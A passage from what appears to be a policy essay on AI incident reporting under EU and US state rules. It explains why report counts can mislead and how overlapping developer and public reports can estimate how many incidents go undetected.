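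The EU code lets a developer put several similar incidents into one report if they occur within the reporting period, so the number of reports can fall while the number of incidents rises. The state definitions are so strict that most years may have no cases. If a disaster of this kind happened once every two years on average, about 61% of years would still have none. A zero in California's first summary would therefore be welcome, but it would be weak evidence that the risk was falling. Less severe incidents and near misses are common enough to show a trend, which is the best argument for collecting reports of them.

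The share of incidents that goes undetected is harder to measure, but the state laws happen to provide a way to estimate it. California, New York and Illinois all accept incident reports from the public as well as from developers. If the two groups find incidents independently, the overlap shows how many both have missed:

estimated total = developers' reports × public reports / incidents in both

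Suppose developers report 12 incidents, the public reports 10, and 6 incidents appear in both sets of reports. The state has seen 16 separate incidents, and the estimated total is 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6), so about four went unreported. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate would be rough with numbers this small, and too low if press coverage led developers and the public to report the same cases. It would also miss incidents inside companies that the public cannot see. For those, a developer could stage harmless incidents without warning its monitoring team and publish the share that the team caught.
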